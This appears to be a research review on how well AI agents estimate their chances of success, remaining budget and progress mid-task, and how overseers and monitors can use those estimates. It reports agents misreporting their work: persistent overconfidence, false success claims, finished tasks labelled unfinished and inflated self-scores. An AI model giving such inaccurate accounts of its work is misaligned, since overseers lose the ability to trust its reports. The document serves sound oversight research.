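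To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, researchers changed the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model answered 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54% between those extremes, so the increase in confidence did not reflect greater knowledge.

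The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the difference they added may partly represent a tendency to abstain rather than a belief about being right. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift partly by the probability of abstaining, so the analysis doesn't rule out this possibility.

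Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore informative about a model's behavior, but it can influence that behavior without being accurate. The models also had to answer with a single number and no written reasoning, which is very different from fixing a bug over dozens of tool calls.

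The same experiments suggest caution about telling an agent to ask for help when its confidence falls below some level. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o explicit thresholds, their fitted model implied that if told to abstain below 46% confidence, it would still abstain half the time when it was 80% confident. The same instruction had almost no effect on Gemma until they reworded it.

Ackerman used a game, rather than self-reports, to test whether models could act on knowledge of their own abilities. To maximize the team's score, the model could answer each question or delegate it to a teammate whose past results it had seen. A model that knows which questions it will get wrong should delegate them. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had previously got that question right was at most 0.3, after controlling for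 visible signs of difficulty. When the spread of the token probabilities was used instead of correctness, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

Newer models generally did better, but most teams scored well below what the better member would have scored alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded that score, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. Visible cues often misled the models. Several delegated more often when a question called for a number, even though they were better than average at those questions.

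In a second game, the model had to change an earlier answer without being shown that answer. Some models managed this more often than chance or simple guessing strategies could explain, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. The models in both games date from 2024 and 2025, so these limits may not apply to the strongest current systems.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested a more basic ability by altering the activations of eight open-weight models and asking them whether their computation had changed. It included sham trials, in which nothing was altered, so a model that always answered yes would score no better than chance. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

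The models nevertheless contained information about the change that they did not put into words. In the two models Ferrara probed, a linear probe detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer separated real from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.65. A copy of that model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 real and all 100 sham trials in its test.

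Noticing an artificial change is different from judging one's chances on a task, and these models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters. Much of the evidence about an agent's chances, such as a failed test, is also written in the prefix, so the agent doesn't need introspection to find it, and anyone else reading the transcript can see it too.

Introspection would matter for information the transcript leaves out, such as when the agent guessed a file format but presented it as fact. These studies give little reason to expect an untrained agent's estimate to include such information reliably, so an overseer should trust the estimate only as far as the accuracy of past estimates justifies. The overseer should also check whether a fresh copy of the agent that sees only the visible transcript predicts success just as well. If it does, the agent's own estimate adds no private information.

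### Forecasting the remaining budget and time

Lin, Wang and colleagues ask the model for a range instead of a probability. At each prefix, the model gives a lower and an upper limit on how much more budget it will need, or declares the task impossible. The budget is usually a number of tokens, but in a simulated warehouse it also includes money, weeks and storage space.

For runs that succeed, a range earns

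score = 1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / actual remaining cost

if it contains the actual cost, and zero if it doesn't. The score can't fall below zero, and declaring a successful run impossible also earns zero. If a run needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6.

This rule doesn't reward an honest statement of uncertainty. Suppose an agent is equally likely to need any number of tokens from 500 to 1,500 to finish. The full range always contains the answer but scores only about 0.09 on average because it is so wide. A range of 1,000 to 1,500 scores about 0.30 on average, even though it is wrong half the time. The share of ranges that contain the actual number, and the direction of the misses, are easier to interpret than this score.

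The researchers tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on the warehouse, a box-pushing puzzle, a search task and real software bugs. On the bugs, the share of ranges that contained the actual cost was lowest for Qwen (6.5%) and highest for GPT-5.2 (44.3%). The highest share on any task was about 50%. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

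Being good at a task did not ensure good forecasts. Claude Opus fixed the most bugs, but GPT-5.2's predicted ranges contained the actual cost more often. In the warehouse task, projecting from average spending so far often predicted the remaining money about as well as the models did, though the models were usually better at predicting storage space.

Coding agents tend to overestimate how many minutes they will need, especially for short tasks. Agents have no built-in clock, so they judge how long they have already worked much more accurately when they can check a clock or see timestamps in their records.

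Neither forecast can replace an estimate of success. The coding agent in the opening example finished with tool calls left but failed the task. The chance of succeeding within a budget is the chance of finishing within it multiplied by the chance that a run that does so is correct. If an agent has a 90% chance of submitting a fix within 70 tool calls and half of such fixes pass the hidden tests, its chance of success is 45%.

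The answer "impossible" in *BAGEN* covers both running out of budget and failing within it. Failures that use little budget may be especially hard to predict. On the search task, where most models took only two to four turns on average, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run as impossible. An overseer also needs to know which kind of failure to expect, because a larger budget could rescue an agent that is making progress but running out of tokens, while an agent about to submit a wrong answer needs someone to check its work.

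## How accurate agents' estimates are while they work

Agents usually overestimate their chances of success while they work. Halfway through a run, their estimates also poorly distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, though the estimates are better on some coding tasks. The main evidence comes from three research groups that published between December 2025 and August 2026. Each collected estimates at several points in a run and compared them with the outcome.

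### Coding agents that stay overconfident

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published results for five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. Each model worked on 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and estimated its chances of success after every tool call. The researchers told each model that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the bug, and that some of the bugs might be impossible for it to fix.

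All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models started out overconfident and became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. The averages cover the same 499 tasks at every step, so accurate estimates would have stayed at the base rate on average.

The Sonnet models got better and then worse at ranking successful runs above failing ones. Early on, they quickly gained confidence in runs that went on to succeed, which raised their AUROC. Their confidence in the failing runs then slowly caught up, and the AUROC fell below where it had been after the first tool call. An overseer would have learned more from these models' early estimates than from their late ones.

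For OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call, but this was not the case for GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Reasoning models were generally no better at estimating than the others. Several Sonnet models also improved sharply when they had to reflect, after submitting, on whether their edits had resolved the issue.

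The overconfidence begins before models start work. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python exercises, and every model overestimated its success rate. In another, they offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. They chose exercises so that each model could solve half of them, and told the model the result after every attempt.

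By the ninth contract, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no profit. The main problem was the estimates, because each model's decisions were consistent with its own: it accepted contracts above a certain level of confidence and declined those below it.

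People are often overconfident too, but they may learn more from doing badly. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models on short tasks such as predicting football results and identifying sketches. After a task, people tended to lower their estimates of how well they had done, but the chatbots did not. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports an extreme case in which Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated it had identified about 14. Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison for their long coding tasks because collecting human data would have cost far more.

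### Confidence that falls in successes and failures alike

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose average fix changes 107 lines across four files. A second copy of the working agent's model gave the estimates.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% of the run | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
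| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.65, 0.58, 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.21 |

Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout, so confidence did not fall mainly in the runs that went on to fail.

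The size of the fall in confidence was no better as a warning of failure. The correlation between the change in confidence and success was −0.03 for GPT and 0.15 for Gemini, neither distinguishable from zero. For Claude it was −0.20, a weak but statistically significant association between larger falls and success. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. An overseer who treated a steep fall as a sign of trouble would have been slightly more likely to stop a good Claude run than a bad one.

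These falling averages break the martingale property. If the estimates at 25% of the run had been truthful, their average would not have fallen by 20 points or more by 75%. However, the property applies only to checkpoints that someone could identify at the time, and the 75% mark is known only after the run ends. For example, if an agent searches for a bug and submits as soon as it finds one, its truthful estimate might fall during the search and jump at the end, so a checkpoint just before the end would record its lowest value.

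This could explain part of the fall, but not the rise that followed. When a copy of the model reviewed the finished work, its average estimate was 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. Accurate estimates would still have averaged the base rate, the share of runs that succeeded. Claude's average had gone from 58% to 17% and back up to 61% on tasks where 27% of runs succeeded. A plausible reason is that the model judged the work by how it looked, and unfinished work looks worse than a finished patch.

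Claude's figures also show why ECE can be misleading. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by the middle of the run, mainly because its average estimate was passing close to the base rate as it fell. Over the same period, its AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance.

Reading the partial work did little to improve the models' estimates. Estimates made before the work began, from only the task description and the code, had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude.

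### Asking for bugs

A reviewer that looks for reasons why a patch is correct will usually find some. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told the second copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate. They tested this only on finished patches, so how well it would work during a run is unknown.

| Model | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, looking for bugs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
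|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In one case, a patch added a single plausible line so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and the patch failed.

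The new prompt only made GPT more pessimistic, lowering its estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Recalibrating its ordinary estimates with a simple formula gave a much better ECE of 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that these two models found real faults. But with 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant. The search for bugs also cost more than twice as much per task, $0.52 against $0.23.

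### Research agents that change direction

On research tasks, agents' confidence becomes informative very late. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models searched the web to answer obscure questions in English (BrowseComp) and Chinese (BrowseComp-zh), and also attempted text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They could make up to 80 tool calls and attempted each question eight times.

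The researchers averaged the AUROC over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, using only runs of at least 11 steps so that they could compare the same points in every run. For stated confidence, the average was about 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 when the run was 90% of the way through, then jumped to 0.85 at the end.

No other signal gave an earlier warning. Four measures based on token probabilities all had a lower average AUROC than stated confidence at the halfway point, and were generally worse at the end too. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

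Li and colleagues tested agreement among the eight finished attempts on two models. Agreement was less informative than stated confidence on the web-search questions, but the best measure of agreement was more informative than stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement largely to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% and then 65% confidence. It then switched to searching for the Nobel laureate (60%), and next combined the two clues (55%). That led it to the right person, and its confidence rose to 95%. The earlier, lower figures were for searches the agent was about to abandon.

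Switches are common on such tasks. The researchers detected them by searching for phrases like "let me try a different approach". This method missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers found, but it rarely flagged one that wasn't there. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, compared with 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches each.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. In GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, the AUROC one step before the last switch and five steps after it was:

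| Questions | Success rate | One step before | Five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The pattern is the same at each level of difficulty, so hard questions alone probably don't explain the result. But the steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching. An overseer watching live can't use the comparison directly, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over.

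The wording of the question may matter as much. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked how confident the agent was that its next action would turn up valuable information. An agent could give a speculative search a 40% chance and still expect to find the answer eventually. On one model, the researchers also tried having the agent write its estimate before each action, and asking for the estimate in a separate question after each step. The estimates from both methods were also weak until late in the run.

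In both alternatives, agents estimated only their chance of reaching the final answer by continuing along the current path. A truthful estimate of success should also include the chance of finding a better path. The results are therefore strong evidence that confidence in the current search predicts the outcome poorly, but weaker evidence about agents that have to estimate their overall chance of success.

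The unfinished runs contained some information about failure that the agent's confidence did not reflect. On BrowseComp, GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's runs and looked for signs of failure such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

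### What a fixed threshold would catch

An overseer could use estimates with an AUROC of 0.60 to flag every run below a fixed level of confidence. Li and colleagues report the precision of this rule (the share of flagged runs that go on to fail) and its recall (the share of failing runs that it flags). Halfway through a run, a threshold of 80% had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.62. Flagging runs at random would have had a precision of 0.62, since 62% of runs failed on average.

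The table converts their averages into approximate numbers for 100 runs, of which 62 fail and 38 succeed.

| When | Flag runs below | Failures flagged (of 62) | Successes flagged (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway | 90% | 60 | 33 |
| At the end | 80% | 29 | 2 |
| At the end | 90% | 47 | 6 |

If the overseer stopped every flagged run halfway, the 80% threshold would stop 18 runs that would have succeeded and let 24 failures continue. The 90% threshold would catch nearly all the failures, but it would stop almost every run. At the end of the run, the 90% threshold catches 47 failures and wrongly flags only six successes. By then it is too late to save computing time on that run, but the overseer can still reject the answer or start again, as Li and colleagues recommend.

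Thresholds as high as 80% and 90% make sense here only because the models were so overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, while 31% of those runs succeeded. At the end, their average confidence was 65%. The researchers tried the whole range of thresholds and found that detection was always worse halfway through than at the end.

### Why the coding results differ

Coding agents gave better estimates when Li and colleagues tested three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Halfway through, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.72 for GLM-4.7 and 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B. At the end, it was between 0.79 and 0.87.

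One possible explanation is that commands have lasting effects. A web search changes nothing, so an agent can abandon it and start again, but a coding agent that has damaged a file must repair it or work with the damage. Early trouble may therefore predict the outcome of a coding run better than that of a search run. Consistent with this, only half of the TerminalBench runs contained a detected change of direction, with an average of 2.1 per run.

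That explanation can't account for all the coding results, because the estimates on SWE-bench Pro were close to chance. The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Who gave the estimate | Tasks | AUROC during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | the working agent | 499 | rose for most OpenAI models, rose and then fell for Claude Sonnet |
| Kaddour and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | a second copy reading the run | 100 | 0.51 to 0.64 halfway |
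| Li and colleagues, TerminalBench | the working agent | 89 | 0.66 to 0.78 halfway |

Who made the estimate may explain why confidence rose for Claude Sonnet and fell for Claude Opus. The Sonnet agents judged their own work, and their earlier estimates stayed in the conversation. The second copy of Opus judged work presented as another agent's and was instructed to look for signs of confusion. A longer run gives it more places to find them. Nobody has tested this explanation by collecting both kinds of estimate on the same runs.

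The tasks differ as well. An agent can raise its AUROC across many tasks by telling easy tasks from hard ones, so a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty can produce a higher figure even if the agent knows nothing about the particular attempt. No model appears in all three experiments, and the Qwen, GLM, Sonnet and Opus models may differ in how they estimate.

Chance could account for some of the disagreement. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, Gemini succeeded only 22 times. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of GPT's estimates before starting ran from 0.50 to 0.75, and the figures during the run are probably about as uncertain because they come from the same 100 tasks. Claude's decline from 0.62 to 0.52 could easily be noise. The SWE-bench Verified experiment is better evidence about trends within a run because it had five times as many tasks, which would make an interval a little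 less than half as wide.

The evidence that the agents are overconfident is much stronger than the evidence for the rankings. Their average estimates of success for finished work were 61% to 77%, while their actual success rates were 22% to 35%. Those gaps are far larger than chance would produce in 100 tasks.

### Tools that retrieve and tools that check

The kind of tool an agent uses also affects its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared web search, which returns information that may be wrong or irrelevant, with running Python code, which gives a definite result. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use it. They measured each version's average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower confidence is better.

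| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, even though it answered more questions correctly. A page that seems relevant can support a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Its confidence in wrong answers fell when it used code, probably because a program that crashes or prints an unexpected number is hard to overlook.

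The reduction was modest, and average confidence in wrong answers remained very high at 0.87. The search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical, so part of the contrast may come from the subject rather than the tool. Xuan and colleagues measured confidence only in final answers, so their results don't show how each search or program changes an agent's estimate during a run.

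Checking helps most when the agent can run the same check as the grader. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, reported when they finished whether they had solved each problem. Of 2,969 reports, 2,959 matched the grader's verdict, and the other ten wrongly claimed success.

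An agent fixing a bug is less able to estimate its chance of success, because its own tests are good evidence only to the extent that they resemble the hidden tests.

The same difference appears among other agent tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured four models' stated confidence after they had finished. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.94. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps and a failed run can look as if nothing went wrong, it was between 0.58 and 0.83.

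### Models released since mid-2026

There is little evidence on how accurate the running estimates of newer, more capable models are. Most of the recent measurements are of an agent's reported progress or its judgment of finished work, and few are of the probability of success it gives during the run.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents end every message with a label for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. On simulated telecom cases, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose a correct label at least 87% of the time before acting and after completion. While the work was under way, they chose a correct label at most 12% of the time, and they usually erred by naming a stage they had already passed.

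GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much better in the middle, with 74% to 100% of labels correct. But after the task was complete, they labelled it correctly only 48% to 64% of the time, and otherwise reported that work remained. Some of these errors may come from different interpretations of "complete", since an agent that has handed a customer to a human may label the problem unsolved. GPT-6 Astra wrapped its labels in a format that the scoring program rejected, so the researchers had to remove the wrapping before its labels could be scored.

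An agent can judge how far along it is more easily than whether it will succeed, because it can correctly report being halfway through a task it will fail. But if it reports a finished task as "partly done", an overseer might let it keep working and undo a good result.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) comes closer to testing running estimates. Eight models carrying out tasks as embodied agents forecast how much of each task they would eventually complete. Before starting, they generally forecast nearly full completion. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, and all eight were more accurate after the task than before it, but they still generally overestimated what they had achieved. The predictable decline in their forecasts is the same fault seen in the falling averages on SWE-bench Pro.

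Models differ widely in how often they correctly report failure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to control a robot and then state whether they have completed the task. Across 75 attempts, GPT-6 Astra correctly reported failure in 70% of the attempts that failed. Claude Opus 5 did so in 37% or 29%, depending on the software that ran it. Some of Opus's failed attempts reached a time or tool-call limit before it stated whether it had completed the task, which lowers its figures. Both models recognized most of their successes.

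On a different task, Opus 5 was too pessimistic. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that passed fewer than half of the tests.

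Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. On the PHP source code, an especially difficult program, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 recognized that the work had gone badly, but scored it at around 70 when the true scores were 7 and 14.5. Subtracting 20 points from every report would have helped with Opus 4.8 but made most of Opus 5's reports less accurate, so an overseer would need to measure the bias again for each new model.

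## Whether the estimate reflects the attempt or only the task's difficulty

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how well a predictor can do just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. Their example uses two bugs from Django, a Python web framework. One agent tried to fix each bug ten times, and succeeded nine times on the first and only once on the second.

Suppose a predictor gives every run on the first bug a 90% chance of success and every run on the second a 10% chance, without using any information from the runs themselves. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

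| Success on | Failure on | Pairs | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| first bug | second bug | 9 × 9 = 81 | the success |
| first bug | first bug | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |
| second bug | second bug | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |
| second bug | first bug | 1 × 1 = 1 | the failure |

The AUROC is (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90, which is higher than any of the figures above for agents' estimates midway through a run. But among attempts at either bug alone, the AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same estimate. An overseer watching ten attempts at the second bug would see 10% on all of them.

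### Pooled, between-task and within-task AUROC

The 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, which compares every success with every failure, whatever tasks they come from. Within-task AUROC compares successes and failures only when the same agent was attempting the same task. Between-task AUROC uses the remaining pairs, which come from different tasks. (Hathidara calculates it slightly differently, by giving every run its task's average estimate, so that all same-task pairs tie.)

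The pooled figure is a weighted average of the other two:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × between-task

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the Django example, w is 18/100, the within-task AUROC is 0.5 and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. With 250 bugs like the first and 250 like the second, again with ten runs each, there are 4,500 same-task pairs, nine per bug. But the 2,500 successes and 2,500 failures make 6.25 million pairs in total, so w is only 0.07%. If the predictor started ranking every same-task pair correctly and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

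A monitor that detected real signs of trouble in a run would usually improve at comparing runs of different tasks, as well as runs of the same task. But the figure pooled across tasks can't show whether the improvement came from signs in the run or from the task's difficulty.

### Position in the run

Estimates can also look informative because of when the agent made them. Hathidara had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and state its chance of success at every step. About 20% of its runs succeeded, but those runs contained only about 6% of the steps, which implies that failed runs were about four times as long on average. A late step was therefore very likely to come from a failed run.

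When Hathidara pooled all the steps, the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.74. A score that used only the step number, and ranked earlier steps higher, reached 0.82. An overseer can't use that score to choose between runs at the same step, because they all get the same score. Over the first three steps, the step-number score had an AUROC of 0.50, while the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.69.

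To remove both difficulty and position, Hathidara compares estimates only at the same step of the same task. On this measure the agent's AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.72. Over the first three steps, its between-task AUROC was 0.83 and its within-task AUROC was 0.61. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model had a within-task AUROC of only 0.46 over those steps, but 0.62 when Hathidara matched steps across the whole run. These agents could therefore tell a little about how an attempt was going, but much more about which tasks they could do. (Hathidara also trained the smaller agent to predict its outcomes, which on ALFWorld mainly improved its ranking of tasks.)

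The sample is small. A within-task score can use only tasks with both a success and a failure, and the smaller model had 20 such tasks out of 128.

Checkpoints set at a fraction of a run's length can also reveal its total length, which helps predict the outcome. At the 25% mark, for example, a prefix of five turns means the run will last 20 turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with Automata, a published monitor that summarizes a run as movement between a small number of states. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Predicting from final length alone gave 0.61.

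Comparing attempts at the same task does not always remove the effects of timing. In one set of pairs in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), each matching a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the model stated its final answer later in the correct attempt 78% of the time. A probe could do well on such pairs by detecting that the model had not answered yet.

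### What repeated runs show

Measuring within-task AUROC requires several runs of the same task by the same agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of such runs:

| Collection | Agents | Tasks | Runs | Mixed outcomes | Same-task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | three Llama 3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 28% | 0.003% |
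| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 22% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 41% | 0.07% |

"Mixed outcomes" is the share of agent–task combinations with at least one success and at least one failure. The last collection also contains 5,000 runs by a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same 500 tasks. LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of assistant work, and the other three collections consist of coding tasks.

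The researchers built a "difficulty oracle" that scores each run by how often the same agent failed on the same task. For the pooled figure, they left out the scored run's own outcome so that it couldn't help predict itself. For the within-task figure, they gave every run of a task the same score, which makes the result exactly 0.5. They also trained classifiers on features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error messages and repetition. On the SWE-agent collection, the results were:

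| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Run so far, after 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| After 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| After 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.50 |

The oracle has a much higher pooled AUROC than a monitor that reads the run, yet it can't distinguish between any two attempts at the same task. The oracle needs earlier attempts, but predictions from cruder information can also outscore a monitor that reads the run. On LiveClawBench, predictions from labels for each task's difficulty and subject had a pooled AUROC of 0.83, about 0.13 higher than that of a classifier that read the early part of the run.

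Published monitors did little better early on. Automata's within-task AUROC was 0.51 after one turn. EarlyEval, which predicts outcomes to make benchmark testing cheaper, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, so that score can only reflect the task. EarlyEval's within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

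Linear probes on the agents' internal activations had an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 over the first ten turns. The experiment on Laguna was large enough to make a true value above about 0.55 unlikely, but not to rule out 0.53. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that such probes can predict failure from an agent's first round, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that early results like this may largely reflect task difficulty. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) also tested coding agents and found a within-task AUROC of 0.50 after 5,000 tokens.

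The same pattern appears when models solve mathematics problems without tools. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to 128 problems, with 256 solutions per problem. A probe on the model's activations after only four tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 when solutions were pooled across problems. When solutions were compared only with others to the same problem, the probe's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, on the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

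Bulut then found a small signal within problems, concentrated in three problems where failures were rare. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. The signal about an attempt can therefore be strong in particular cases even when the average is close to chance.

For at least some agents, signals also became stronger later in runs. The rise in the SWE-agent table could have come from short runs dropping out, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. For the stronger agent in SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through 20 turns.

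Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (correlation −0.66). Within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are very uncertain because the 17 models share only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 each. The difference was similar but smaller in the SWE-agent runs after ten turns, with 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter one. If this trend holds, monitors tested on weak agents will look better than they would on the agents people deploy.

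Even better monitors may be unable to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones early in a task. Before the first action, every attempt at a task has the same history, so even a perfectly truthful estimate has a within-task AUROC of 0.5. If the outcome depends on a choice at step 30, there may be no sign of it at step 5.

Most of these results concern external monitors and probes. Hathidara's figures for the agent's own confidence are a little higher, but they come from small models playing a text game.

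### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested how useful each kind of information is under a fixed token budget by replaying recorded runs. At each turn, a policy picks a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. The tokens used in that run count against the budget. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible.

Information about task difficulty more than tripled the number of tasks solved. With a budget of 2 million tokens, taking tasks in turn solved 53 tasks on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's runs. Ranking tasks by Laguna's success rate on them, divided by their average token use, solved 167. A policy that used Qwen's own success rates solved 173. Laguna's success rates worked nearly as well as Qwen's own because the two models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.86.

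Stopping runs helped much less. On Laguna's runs, a policy that stopped attempts based on Automata's prediction after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by difficulty. The stopping policy did no better than taking tasks in turn and letting every run finish. Adding Automata to the difficulty policy lowered the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

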